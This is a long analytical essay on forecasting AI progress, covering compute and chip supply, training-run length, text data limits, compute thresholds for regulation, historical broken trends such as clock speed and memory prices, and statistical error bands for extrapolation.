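Supply has grown quickly in spite of this. The computing power of Google's chips shipped through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. But demand has grown too. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and in November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand as outstripping supply.

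The audit's central estimate was that one developer could have about 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030. So far, that looks somewhat low. By the end of 2025, the industry had sold about 20 million in total, and that total had tripled during the year. If it keeps tripling every year, it will reach 500 million near the end of 2028, and a developer with a fifth of them would reach the estimated 100 million over a year early. If growth slows to 2.5× per year, the developer would reach it in mid-2029.

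The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they have 20% and their compute grows 4× per year while the world total grows 3×, their share grows by a third each year. At that rate, it doubles in 2.4 years (ln 2 / ln(4/3)) and reaches 80% in less than five.

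Once AI companies can't take a larger share of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total. Keeping up 4× annual growth would then require capital expenditure to more than double every year, even with better chips. If it only doubled each year, it would still rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current US GDP. Epoch AI considers that possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. But it doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat.

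### The length of training runs

Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4× per year since 2020. This growth has a limit because, past a certain run length, a developer would get a better model by starting later with better chips and algorithms.

The best length follows from a short derivation. Suppose a run has to end on a fixed date and lasts L years. A longer run has more time to compute, but starts earlier with worse technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate r, the result is proportional to

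L · e^(−rL)

This is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× per year and hardware 1.35×, so r is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, runs reach this length in May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Faster algorithmic progress lowers the limit. With the newer estimate of 6× per year, the best length for a training run falls to 5.7 months, and the same trend in training time would have passed that in early 2026. The derivation assumes that developers can't change anything during a run, but in practice they can add new chips, which weakens the reason to wait for better hardware.

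Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Training time now grows 1.4× per year and compute 5×, so the share is about a fifth on a logarithmic scale. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6× per year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but that would use up the available chips and power sooner.

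### Text

Forecasts of when AI developers will run out of text have changed more than forecasts of the other limits. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022) estimated that developers would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026. The 2024 revision put the date between 2026 and 2032. By 2024, researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as hand-picked sources and that a model could learn from the same text several times. The revision estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

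The time-to-limit formula gives similar dates. The compute and 405 billion parameters of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model imply that it trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024. Training datasets triple each year, so they would reach the stock of 300 trillion tokens in ln(300 / 15.6) / ln 3, or 2.7 years, which is spring 2027. The low estimate of the stock gives early 2026, and the high one gives spring 2028.

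Some of these dates have passed or are close, and pretraining has not stalled. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in any of the previous three years. The company hasn't disclosed how much of that drop came from new data, so the drop doesn't prove that text is plentiful. But it is evidence against the idea that a fixed stock of human writing would stop progress around now.

Developers have also found training material that people didn't write, such as synthetic text. In reinforcement learning, a single problem can produce thousands of attempts for a model to learn from. This training uses up compute and good problems whose answers a program can check. Synthetic text also needs checking, because a model can learn the mistakes in it. For subjects such as mathematics and programming, the 2022 forecast now seems to describe a limit on one method of training. Where answers are hard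 to check, running out of human text could matter much more.

### One-off boosts that look like trends

A growth rate can also fall without any resource running out, if part of the past growth came from a change that can happen only once. The shift of compute toward reinforcement learning may be an example. Suppose a developer starts by using 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and increases that ratio tenfold each year. After two years, the two amounts are equal. From then on, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the developer's total compute, so the extra growth from the shift ends.

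A boost of this kind moves the trend forward without making it permanently steeper. Suppose time horizons normally double every 7 months, and reinforcement learning shortens this to 4 months for one year. The horizon then doubles 3 times that year instead of 1.7 times, which puts it about 9 months ahead of the original trend, where it stays. But a forecast that extends the 4-month doubling for another three years will be too high by a factor of about 14.

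There is good evidence that something like this happened. Time horizons grew faster once developers introduced reasoning models, which rely on reinforcement learning. By July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the scale of its reinforcement learning nearly matched that of its pretraining. Growth didn't slow soon afterward, as it should have if this were the whole explanation. The measured horizon rose from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every four and a half months. Either reinforcement learning took longer to catch up with pretraining than expected from Grok 4, or other improvements kept growth going, such as OpenAI's return to larger pretraining runs. That return could also be a one-off boost.

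Higher spending per task is the other suspected boost. A model can score higher by working longer on each problem, but this also costs more. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* examines the cost of running models on METR's tasks and reaches the conclusion in its title. A reader of the post suggested checking whether the cost doubles faster than the time horizon does.

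The comparison works because a person also costs more for a longer task. If an eight-hour task costs a model twice as much as a four-hour one, the model's cost relative to a person's stays the same. But suppose the horizon doubles every 4 months and the model's cost for a task of that length doubles every 3. In a year the horizon grows 8× and the cost 16×, so the model's cost relative to a person's doubles. A model that starts at 3% of the human cost would match it in about five years. Growth that depends on rising spending can therefore last for some time if the initial cost is low enough.

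Redwood Research's conclusion is more convincing than the evidence against it, because it rests on costs for the same tasks that METR uses to measure progress. Some of the early gains from reasoning models did come from longer answers. Total spending is also clearly rising. OpenAI's researchers spend far more on agents than they did in the spring, and Axios reported that usage was growing faster than the cost of computing was falling. But those totals combine growth in the number of tasks with growth in spending per task, and only higher spending per task would inflate the time horizon.

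### How slower compute growth would delay longer time horizons

If compute growth slows, a forecaster also needs to know how much capability growth will slow with it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to answer this. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

growth of horizon = ε · (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

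The growth rates are logarithmic. ε measures how strongly the horizon responds to compute. Its estimated value is 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8.

They then assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute, and that new ideas get harder to find. Under these assumptions, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, the right-hand side of the formula is proportional to the growth rate of that total, so halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the horizon. For example, if compute growth slowed from 4× to 2× per year, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 7 months to 14.

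To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same and only compute changes. The relationship was close to a straight line when both axes were logarithmic, with an R² of 0.95 after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its compute, though the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They call the evidence limited because it comes from only two families.

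For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. In that projection, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. They compared the result with the 7-month doubling trend:

| Time horizon | Delay compared with the trend |
|---|---|
| One week, 50% success | 2 years |
| One month, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
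| One month, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress they need happens after the slowdown begins. If the doubling time goes from 7 to 14 months at the start of 2028, a milestone that still needs two doublings at that point comes 14 months late, and one that needs six comes 42 months late.

Adding human researchers to the model changes the results only slightly. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing for the flattening at the top has a large effect, raising the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven. The model also assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI speeds up its own development without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a feedback loop starts, if it ever does.

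Part of the forecast is already out of date. A trend that reaches one month of work (about 167 hours) in 2029 would reach 40 hours roughly 14 months earlier, but models reached 40 hours in November 2026, before the projected slowdown in compute had begun. Even if the doubling time went back to 7 months now, the one-month horizon would arrive around the start of 2028, so a delay until 2033 looks unlikely, at least on tasks that a program can score. The warning still applies to much longer tasks and to higher success rates.

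The faster growth is also a problem for the claim that horizons and compute grow in proportion. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× in both 2024 and 2025, with no sign of a speed-up to explain why horizons started doubling about every 4 months instead of every 7. Something other than the amount of compute must have contributed. The old relationship could return if this was a one-off boost, but if AI was helping with research, the model leaves out the most important factor.

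### The reply that limits get worked around

Some forecasters distrust all such calculations and would rather extend the straight line. They point out that experts have predicted the end of Moore's law many times, but engineers kept finding a way past each obstacle. Known obstacles are easier to list than solutions nobody has invented yet. In 1990, few forecasters would have counted even on extreme ultraviolet light, which now prints the finest features on chips, although researchers had demonstrated an early version of the technique in 1986.

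The past two years support this reply. Developers short of text turned to synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The forecast about text failed because it accounted for only one way of training. Developers short of grid connections spread their data centers over several sites. Anthropic couldn't have paid for its chips itself, so it borrowed against future lease payments.

However, most of these solutions cost money or use more compute, so they strain the budget further. AI developers also have to find solutions much faster than chipmakers did under Moore's law. With a doubling every two years, chipmakers had six to seven years to achieve each tenfold increase. At 5× per year, AI developers have 17 months. Ten more years of growth at that rate would require about ten million times as much training compute as today. Better algorithms can keep capabilities improving after compute growth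 slows, but they can't sustain the compute trend.

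## Growth trends that slowed, stopped or reversed

For decades, engineers overcame every obstacle to putting more transistors on a chip. But chip clock speeds, whose growth had been among the steadiest in computing, stalled around 2004. Memory prices, chip sales and the size of language models have since also departed from their trends, each for a different reason.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second. The table lists some of Intel's fastest desktop chips.

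| Processor | Release | Clock speed | Growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | October 1985 | 16 MHz | |
| Pentium | March 1993 | 66 MHz | 1.2× per year |
| Pentium III | March 2000 | 1 GHz | 1.5× |
| Pentium 4 | November 2002 | 3.06 GHz | 1.5× |
| Pentium 4 | November 2004 | 3.8 GHz | 1.1× |
| Core i9-14900KS | March 2024 | 6.2 GHz (in short bursts) | 1.03× |

If clock speeds had grown 1.5× per year from 3.06 GHz in November 2002, they would have reached 10 GHz in late 2005. Intel hoped that the basic design of the Pentium 4 would eventually reach 10 GHz. In the 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, chipmakers jointly forecast 6.7 GHz in 2007 and 11.5 GHz in 2010. But in October 2004, Intel canceled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 it had already announced. It moved to chips with two processors, each running more slowly.

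The cause was heat. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Shrinking divides C by k and V by k, and a smaller transistor can switch k times as fast. Power per transistor therefore changes by (1/k) · (1/k²) · k, or 1/k². Each transistor also takes up 1/k² of the area, so a square millimeter of chip gives off as much heat as before. This result, known as Dennard scaling, let chipmakers raise the clock speed with each generation at no cost in heat.

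Dennard scaling stopped working because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor needs a certain voltage to turn on, and lowering that threshold by about a tenth of a volt lets roughly ten times as much current leak through when the transistor is off. Once the supply voltage had fallen to about one volt, the leakage became too large to accept. If the voltage stays fixed while a transistor's dimensions shrink by a factor of k, its capacitance falls by k and its switching frequency rises by k, so it uses the same power as before. However, k² times as many transistors fit into the same area. In a typical generation k was 1.4, so the heat per square millimeter roughly doubled each time.

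People in the industry foresaw this. In February 2001, the Intel executive Pat Gelsinger told a chip conference that if designs continued on their current course, processors would match the power density of a nuclear reactor by 2005 and a rocket nozzle by 2010. *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage Is 6 to 8 FO4 Inverter Delays* (Hrishikesh et al., 2002) split the trend into its sources, as Moore had done in 1975, and found that smaller transistors had supplied only half of the previous decade's growth in clock speed. The other half came from dividing each instruction into shorter steps, which let the clock tick faster but meant that less happened at each tick. The paper calculated that taking this method further could at most double performance on ordinary programs. Clock speeds were still on trend in late 2002 and showed no sign of either limit.

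Transistor counts kept rising. The Pentium 4 of early 2004 had 125 million transistors and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, so the count doubled about every two years. Some of that growth came from making bigger chips. The H100 has about seven times the area of the Pentium 4, so transistors per square millimeter doubled only about every 2.8 years. The H100 runs at just under 2 GHz, a speed the Pentium 4 had reached in 2001, and gets its performance from doing thousands of calculations at once. Someone who measured progress in computing by clock speed would have concluded in 2004 that it had ended, and would have missed the hardware behind modern AI.

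### Memory prices

The price of memory fell for even longer than clock speeds rose. AI Impacts, a research group that studies long-run technology trends, reported in *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* (2020) that the price of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, had fallen tenfold about every five years since 1957, or 37% a year. After 2010, it fell much more slowly, by about 15% a year, a rate at which a tenfold drop would take about 14 years.

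That slowdown alone was enough to make a long forecast badly wrong. Extending the old trend from 2010 to 2025 would make memory a thousand times cheaper, while the slower rate would make it about 12 times cheaper.

Memory prices then began to rise. According to Reuters, Samsung raised its price for a 32-gigabyte memory module from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November. At a decline of 15% a year, the price would take almost three years to return to $149. Prices kept rising in 2026, and the market researcher TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to nearly double in the first quarter.

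AI data centers caused most of this. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and making a gigabyte of it takes about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's DRAM. When they move production lines to high-bandwidth memory, which is more profitable, less ordinary DRAM is left for phones and laptops, and new factories take years to build.

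Forecasters initially underestimated the effects of the memory shortage. In December 2025, the market researcher IDC already knew about the shortage but expected smartphone shipments to fall by only about 1% in 2026. A year later, IDC expected a fall of about 14%, with the average phone costing about 29% more, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders account for about half of the available memory capacity. Cheap phones are affected most because memory is a larger part of their cost. IDC expects 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025.

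There were early signs that memory prices would rise. SK Hynix said in May 2024 that it had sold out of high-bandwidth memory for that year and nearly all of the next, and Epoch AI's 2024 audit of limits to AI growth named this kind of memory as a bottleneck. But the price of ordinary DRAM alone gave little reason to worry, because in 2023 it was in a slump and manufacturers were cutting production. Memory has always gone through booms and gluts, and prices also more than doubled between 2016 and 2018 before collapsing, so the current rise may well reverse once new factories open.

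The episode also shows a weakness of using prices to track technological progress. A price includes the seller's profit, which in a shortage can grow much faster than engineers cut costs. The cost of making a bit of memory may have kept falling throughout 2025 and 2026 while buyers paid several times as much for it as before.

### AI chip sales

Demand for AI chips, which drove up memory prices, has grown more slowly since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× per year since.

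At the end of 2023, a forecaster who extended that year's growth rate of 6× per year would have predicted that quarterly sales would grow about 140-fold (6^2.75) over the 2.75 years to the third quarter of 2026. Sales grew 2.5× per year, or about 12-fold, so the forecast would have been 11 times too high.

A calculation in dollars would have exposed the problem. Nvidia's data center business took in $18.4 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2024. Chip performance per dollar has since improved by about 1.5× per year, so for computing power to grow 6× per year, spending has to grow 4× per year. At that rate, after 2.75 years buyers would have been paying Nvidia about $830 billion a quarter, or $3.3 trillion a year, a tenth of US GDP.

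Chip sales grew fast in 2023 because cloud companies were rushing to catch up from a low base. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few companies owned chips suited to large language models, and Nvidia's much faster H100 was just reaching customers. After this one-time catch-up, sales could grow only as fast as budgets and factories allowed.

In December 2023, Nvidia's competitor AMD predicted that the market for AI chips would grow by a little over 70% a year, from $45 billion in 2023 to more than $400 billion in 2027. That growth rate was roughly right. Multiplying 1.7 by the later improvement in performance per dollar gives growth in computing power of 2.5× per year, which is the rate Epoch AI has measured. But AMD's dollar figures were too low. They implied less than $80 billion for the whole industry in 2024, while Nvidia's data center business alone took in about $115 billion in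 its fiscal year to January 2025.

This trend slowed the least of all those covered here. A 2.5-fold rise each year is still faster than Moore's law ever was. But the current rate depends on a few large suppliers. According to Epoch AI, the recent doubling of Broadcom's shipments helped sustain it. Another one-time jump like that could make the trend look steeper than it is, as the H100 did in 2023.

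### Model size

For several years, people usually described how advanced a language model was by its number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in June 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, parameter counts grew about 40× per year.

In August 2021, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with about 1.8 trillion, according to a widely repeated leak. That is roughly ten times as many as GPT-3, or growth of 2.3× per year.

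Frontier models then became smaller. Erdil (2024) estimated in the Epoch AI article *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, give or take a factor of two. Developers had stopped publishing parameter counts, so Erdil inferred them from the models' prices and how fast they produced text, since a larger model is slower and more expensive to run on the same hardware.

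In March 2022, a year before GPT-4, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The paper compared two models trained with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, did better on almost every test.

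That explains why growth in model size slowed. It probably reversed mainly because the models had so many users. A developer trains a model once and then runs it billions of times, and each token it produces takes about two operations per parameter. When hundreds of millions of people use a model, the developer can save computation overall by making it smaller than is ideal for training and training it on more text to compensate. Distillation from larger models also made small ones better.

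Counting parameters has also become harder. Most large models now use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some of the parameters for each token. GPT-4 reportedly used this design, with about 280 billion of its 1.8 trillion parameters active for each token. A chart that mixes total and active parameters can therefore show a false sixfold rise or fall.

### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

Training compute for OpenAI's flagship models kept rising for longer than their size did. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. When GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that each increase of 0.5 in a GPT model's version number meant about ten times as much pretraining compute. By this rule of thumb, GPT-5 should have used about 100 times as much as GPT-4, or 2 × 10²⁷ operations.

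GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model. Prices reflected the change, with developers paying $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $1.25 for GPT-5.

A forecaster who relied on version numbers would have had to ignore several months' notice from OpenAI, as well as the gains from reasoning training already visible in o1. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4.5 would be the last model in the series without built-in reasoning and that GPT-5 would combine several of the company's technologies, including the reasoning model o3. In April, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers.

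Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, and the rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 suggests that the company returned to large training runs.

### How many models exceed 10²⁶ operations

Industry-wide forecasts of training compute face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first notable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a central projection of about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

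The method has three steps. It projects the largest training run of each year from investment, hardware and the length of the run, which together give growth of 4.6× per year. It then assumes that other models fall below the largest one in about the same pattern as in 2010 to 2024, when a few models came close and many used far less. Finally, it projects the number of notable models, which had grown 18% a year, and draws that many from the pattern. The projection comes in three versions:

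| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI also lowered its investment figures, because the training runs in the median and aggressive versions would together have needed an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030. Each training run counts as one model, however many products come out of it, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once because R1 is V3 with further training.

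On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new records, used less than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Many used "considerably less". This doesn't fit easily with the picture above. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

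The straight line fitted to the training compute of five large models, from GPT-3 to Grok-3, reaches about 3 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026. The lower end of the 90% range for a single new model is roughly 2.5 × 10²⁶. Some of the year's most capable models used at least 30 times less compute than the trend line gives, which puts them below that range.

#### Whether the projection was wrong

Kaplan was speaking about one company and said "most", so the statement can't refute a count of the whole industry. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute and replied to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Several Claude versions may also share a training run, in which case few of them would have counted separately. If analysts had counted five Anthropic runs above the threshold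 and only two were, an industry total of 30 would fall to 27.

The forecast would change much more if compute estimates for other secretive developers are also too high. The projection has compute growing 4.6× per year, so if all the estimates are four times too high, the forecast is delayed by ln 4 / ln 4.6, or 0.9 years. In this conservative version, the count at the start of 2027 would be close to the one originally projected for early 2026, about 10. Nobody outside the companies can currently tell which version is more accurate.

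Epoch AI's trend of 5× growth per year may still hold despite the disclosure, because it tracks the five models with the most compute at any time, which may not include Claude models. The largest runs could keep growing at that rate even if many of the best models come from smaller runs. Epoch AI last updated the figure on November 5, a month before Kaplan's post, so it doesn't reflect the new information.

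#### Why the estimates ran high

Nesov's own estimate shows how an outsider can go wrong. He had put the original training of the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, based mainly on what Anthropic charges for the models and what profit it probably makes. From that he inferred 650 billion active parameters, with 120 tokens of training text for each. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives

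6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (120 × 650 × 10⁹) = 3.0 × 10²⁶

After Kaplan's post, he revised this to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (450 × 10⁹) × (60 × 450 × 10⁹) = 7.3 × 10²⁵

Training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, because a larger model is also trained on proportionally more text. Cutting the parameters by 31% therefore roughly halves the compute, and halving the text per parameter halves it again. To make the smaller model fit the same prices, Nesov also had to assume that Anthropic's chips reach about 40% of their potential when serving customers, instead of 60% to 70%. The original assumptions were all reasonable, but together they were off by a factor of at least three. The revised numbers are still guesses that he chose to fit the disclosure.

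#### What a training run costs

Better algorithms are the obvious explanation for how a model with so little compute can be among the best, and the one Kaplan gives. If algorithmic efficiency improves 6× per year, then 10²⁶ operations in early 2026 achieve what would have taken about 2 × 10²⁸ with the methods of early 2023, a thousand times the compute of GPT-4. At the older estimate of 3× per year, the equivalent would be about 130 times GPT-4's compute.

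A training run of 10²⁶ operations would also be a small expense for Anthropic. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If it reaches 40% of that in training and costs $2 an hour to rent, the run would cost about $140 million. Epoch AI's Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, so the run would take less than a day and a half of that budget.

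The rest goes to serving customers, running experiments and developing models that Anthropic hasn't released. Much of it probably supports the algorithmic progress that keeps the final runs so small. Kaplan can therefore call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research while arguing that the compute used in a single training run reveals little about the model. Total spending on research compute may now be the better input to track, though companies seldom disclose it.

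#### Consequences for rules based on compute

Lawmakers adopted training compute as a measure because it was easy to define and seemed to track capability. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Epoch AI warned alongside its projection that a fixed threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. Judging by Kaplan's figures, however, a threshold of 10²⁶ may miss some of the strongest models.

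backslashN considers this very bad news for proposals to control AI through international monitoring of large computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that only monitored clusters are big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than everyone thought, smaller and unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter draws the more limited conclusion that secret projects would be easier, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

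Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods have become about three times as efficient since then. Matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations, or roughly four months on 25,000 H100s. This is a fair point about today, but if efficiency improves 3× to 6× per year, the requirement would fall below 10²⁵ within about two years. A threshold would have to fall at the same pace to keep covering the same capability, and lowering it would include more harmless models.

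### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, part of the fast growth came from a change that could not be repeated indefinitely. Chip designers could divide instructions into shorter steps only so many times. Cloud companies could go from having few AI chips to having many only once, and language models could catch up with the available compute only once. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling of training compute, which ended around 2018, probably had a similar cause.

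The growth curves themselves seldom showed that a trend was about to end. Clock speeds stayed on trend until about two years before Intel gave up on raising them, but measurements of heat and pipeline length showed that they couldn't stay on it. For chip sales, the evidence was in the dollar amounts, and for model size, it was in an experiment on how to divide compute between parameters and training text. World population growth similarly slowed because families got smaller. Memory prices are a partial exception, because their decline had visibly slowed fifteen years before it reversed.

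Experts also forecast past limits they knew about. Intel executives heard Gelsinger's warning in 2001, and the company still planned for 4 GHz in 2004. An industry roadmap is partly a target that companies have agreed on, so the people who write it tend to assume that someone will solve the problems it lists.

The most useful distinction for a forecaster is between a trend that hit a limit and one that people chose to abandon. Clock speed hit a physical limit, and twenty years of engineering have not restored its earlier growth. Developers stopped making models larger because smaller ones served their purpose better, and they can reverse that choice when costs change. OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat for about three years for a similar reason, then fell quickly. A shortage, such as the one in memory, falls between the two because spending can end it, but only after several years.

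People also rarely want the quantity on the chart for its own sake. Computer buyers wanted fast programs, and AI developers want capable models. Once there were more efficient ways to get them, clock speed and parameter counts stopped being good guides to progress, and the same may be happening to training compute. Benchmarks hide progress for a different reason, which is that scores can't rise past the maximum. In all of these cases, a second indicator closer to the final result would have shown that progress continued. Epoch AI's capability index is such an indicator for training compute. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 points on it, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

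Anthropic's next large model will show whether its modest training runs were a choice or a lasting change. Nesov expects the company to start a delayed pretraining run in January 2027 and guesses it will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. That would be at least 15 times as many as most 2026 Claude models used, but only a quarter of what he expected before Kaplan's post.

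## How accurate past extrapolations have been

Researchers can test extrapolation by hindcasting many trends. They hide the later part of each record, forecast it from the earlier part and score the result. This is a fairer test than a list of broken trends, which can't show how often extrapolation fails because every trend on it was chosen for having broken.

### Hindcasts of technology costs

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well six formulas would have predicted the past unit costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. The general form of Moore's law assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, while Wright's law assumes that it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's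 law was almost as accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison.

The two laws nearly tied because production also tends to grow exponentially. If production doubles every three years, "10% cheaper with each doubling" and "10% cheaper every three years" are the same forecast. The forecasts would differ only if production growth sped up or slowed down, and the data contained too few such cases to test which law predicts better.

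Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of 2 either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about 5. They put the cost of industrial-scale solar at two-thirds of the home figure, which makes the 2020 forecast 4 cents for large plants. The world average for large plants that year was about 5.7 cents, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, which is higher than the forecast but within the expected error.

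### A trend as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how large such errors should be. Ordinary regression treats a bad year as a temporary departure from a fixed line. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + shock

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and the shocks are independent with variance σ². The shocks accumulate, so a bad year raises the path of costs in all later years.

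To forecast τ years ahead, take the latest value and add τ times the average change over the past m years. This forecast has two sources of error:

- The coming τ years bring τ new shocks, whose variances add up to σ²τ.
- The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is σ²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ².

The past and future shocks are independent, so the total variance is

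σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts of the error are equal when τ = m, meaning the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. New shocks cause most of the error at shorter horizons, and the error in the growth rate dominates beyond that.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the latest five yearly changes. The errors grew about as predicted as the forecasts looked further ahead, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula gives, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks partly reinforce each other. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

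Faster progress was also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, σ rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, which suggests that AI's rapid progress will be harder to forecast.

### An error band for a short AI series

*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates time horizons from the WeirdML benchmark. It covers ten models, from GPT-4 in June 2023, at 24 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at 37.7 hours. The time horizon rose by 1.97 orders of magnitude in 2.67 years, a drift of 0.74 orders of magnitude per year, or 5.5× growth per year.

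Because the releases are unevenly spaced, the squared difference between actual and expected growth for each of the nine gaps between models is divided by the length of that gap in years. The nine results add up to 0.70. Dividing by 8 (one less than the number of gaps, because the drift is also an estimate) gives σ² = 0.088, so σ is 0.30 orders of magnitude. A typical shock over one year is therefore a factor of 2.

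With m = 2.67, the standard error one year ahead is 0.30 × √(1 + 1/2.67), or 0.35 orders of magnitude. With so few data points, a 90% band extends 1.86 standard errors above and below the forecast.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 90% band | Factor each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 hours | 47 to 920 hours | 4.4 |
| 3 | 6,300 hours | 260 to 150,000 hours | 25 |
| 5 | 190,000 hours | 1,600 to 23 million hours | 120 |

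The five-year band runs from less than one year of human work to more than 11,000 years, which is too wide to be of much use.

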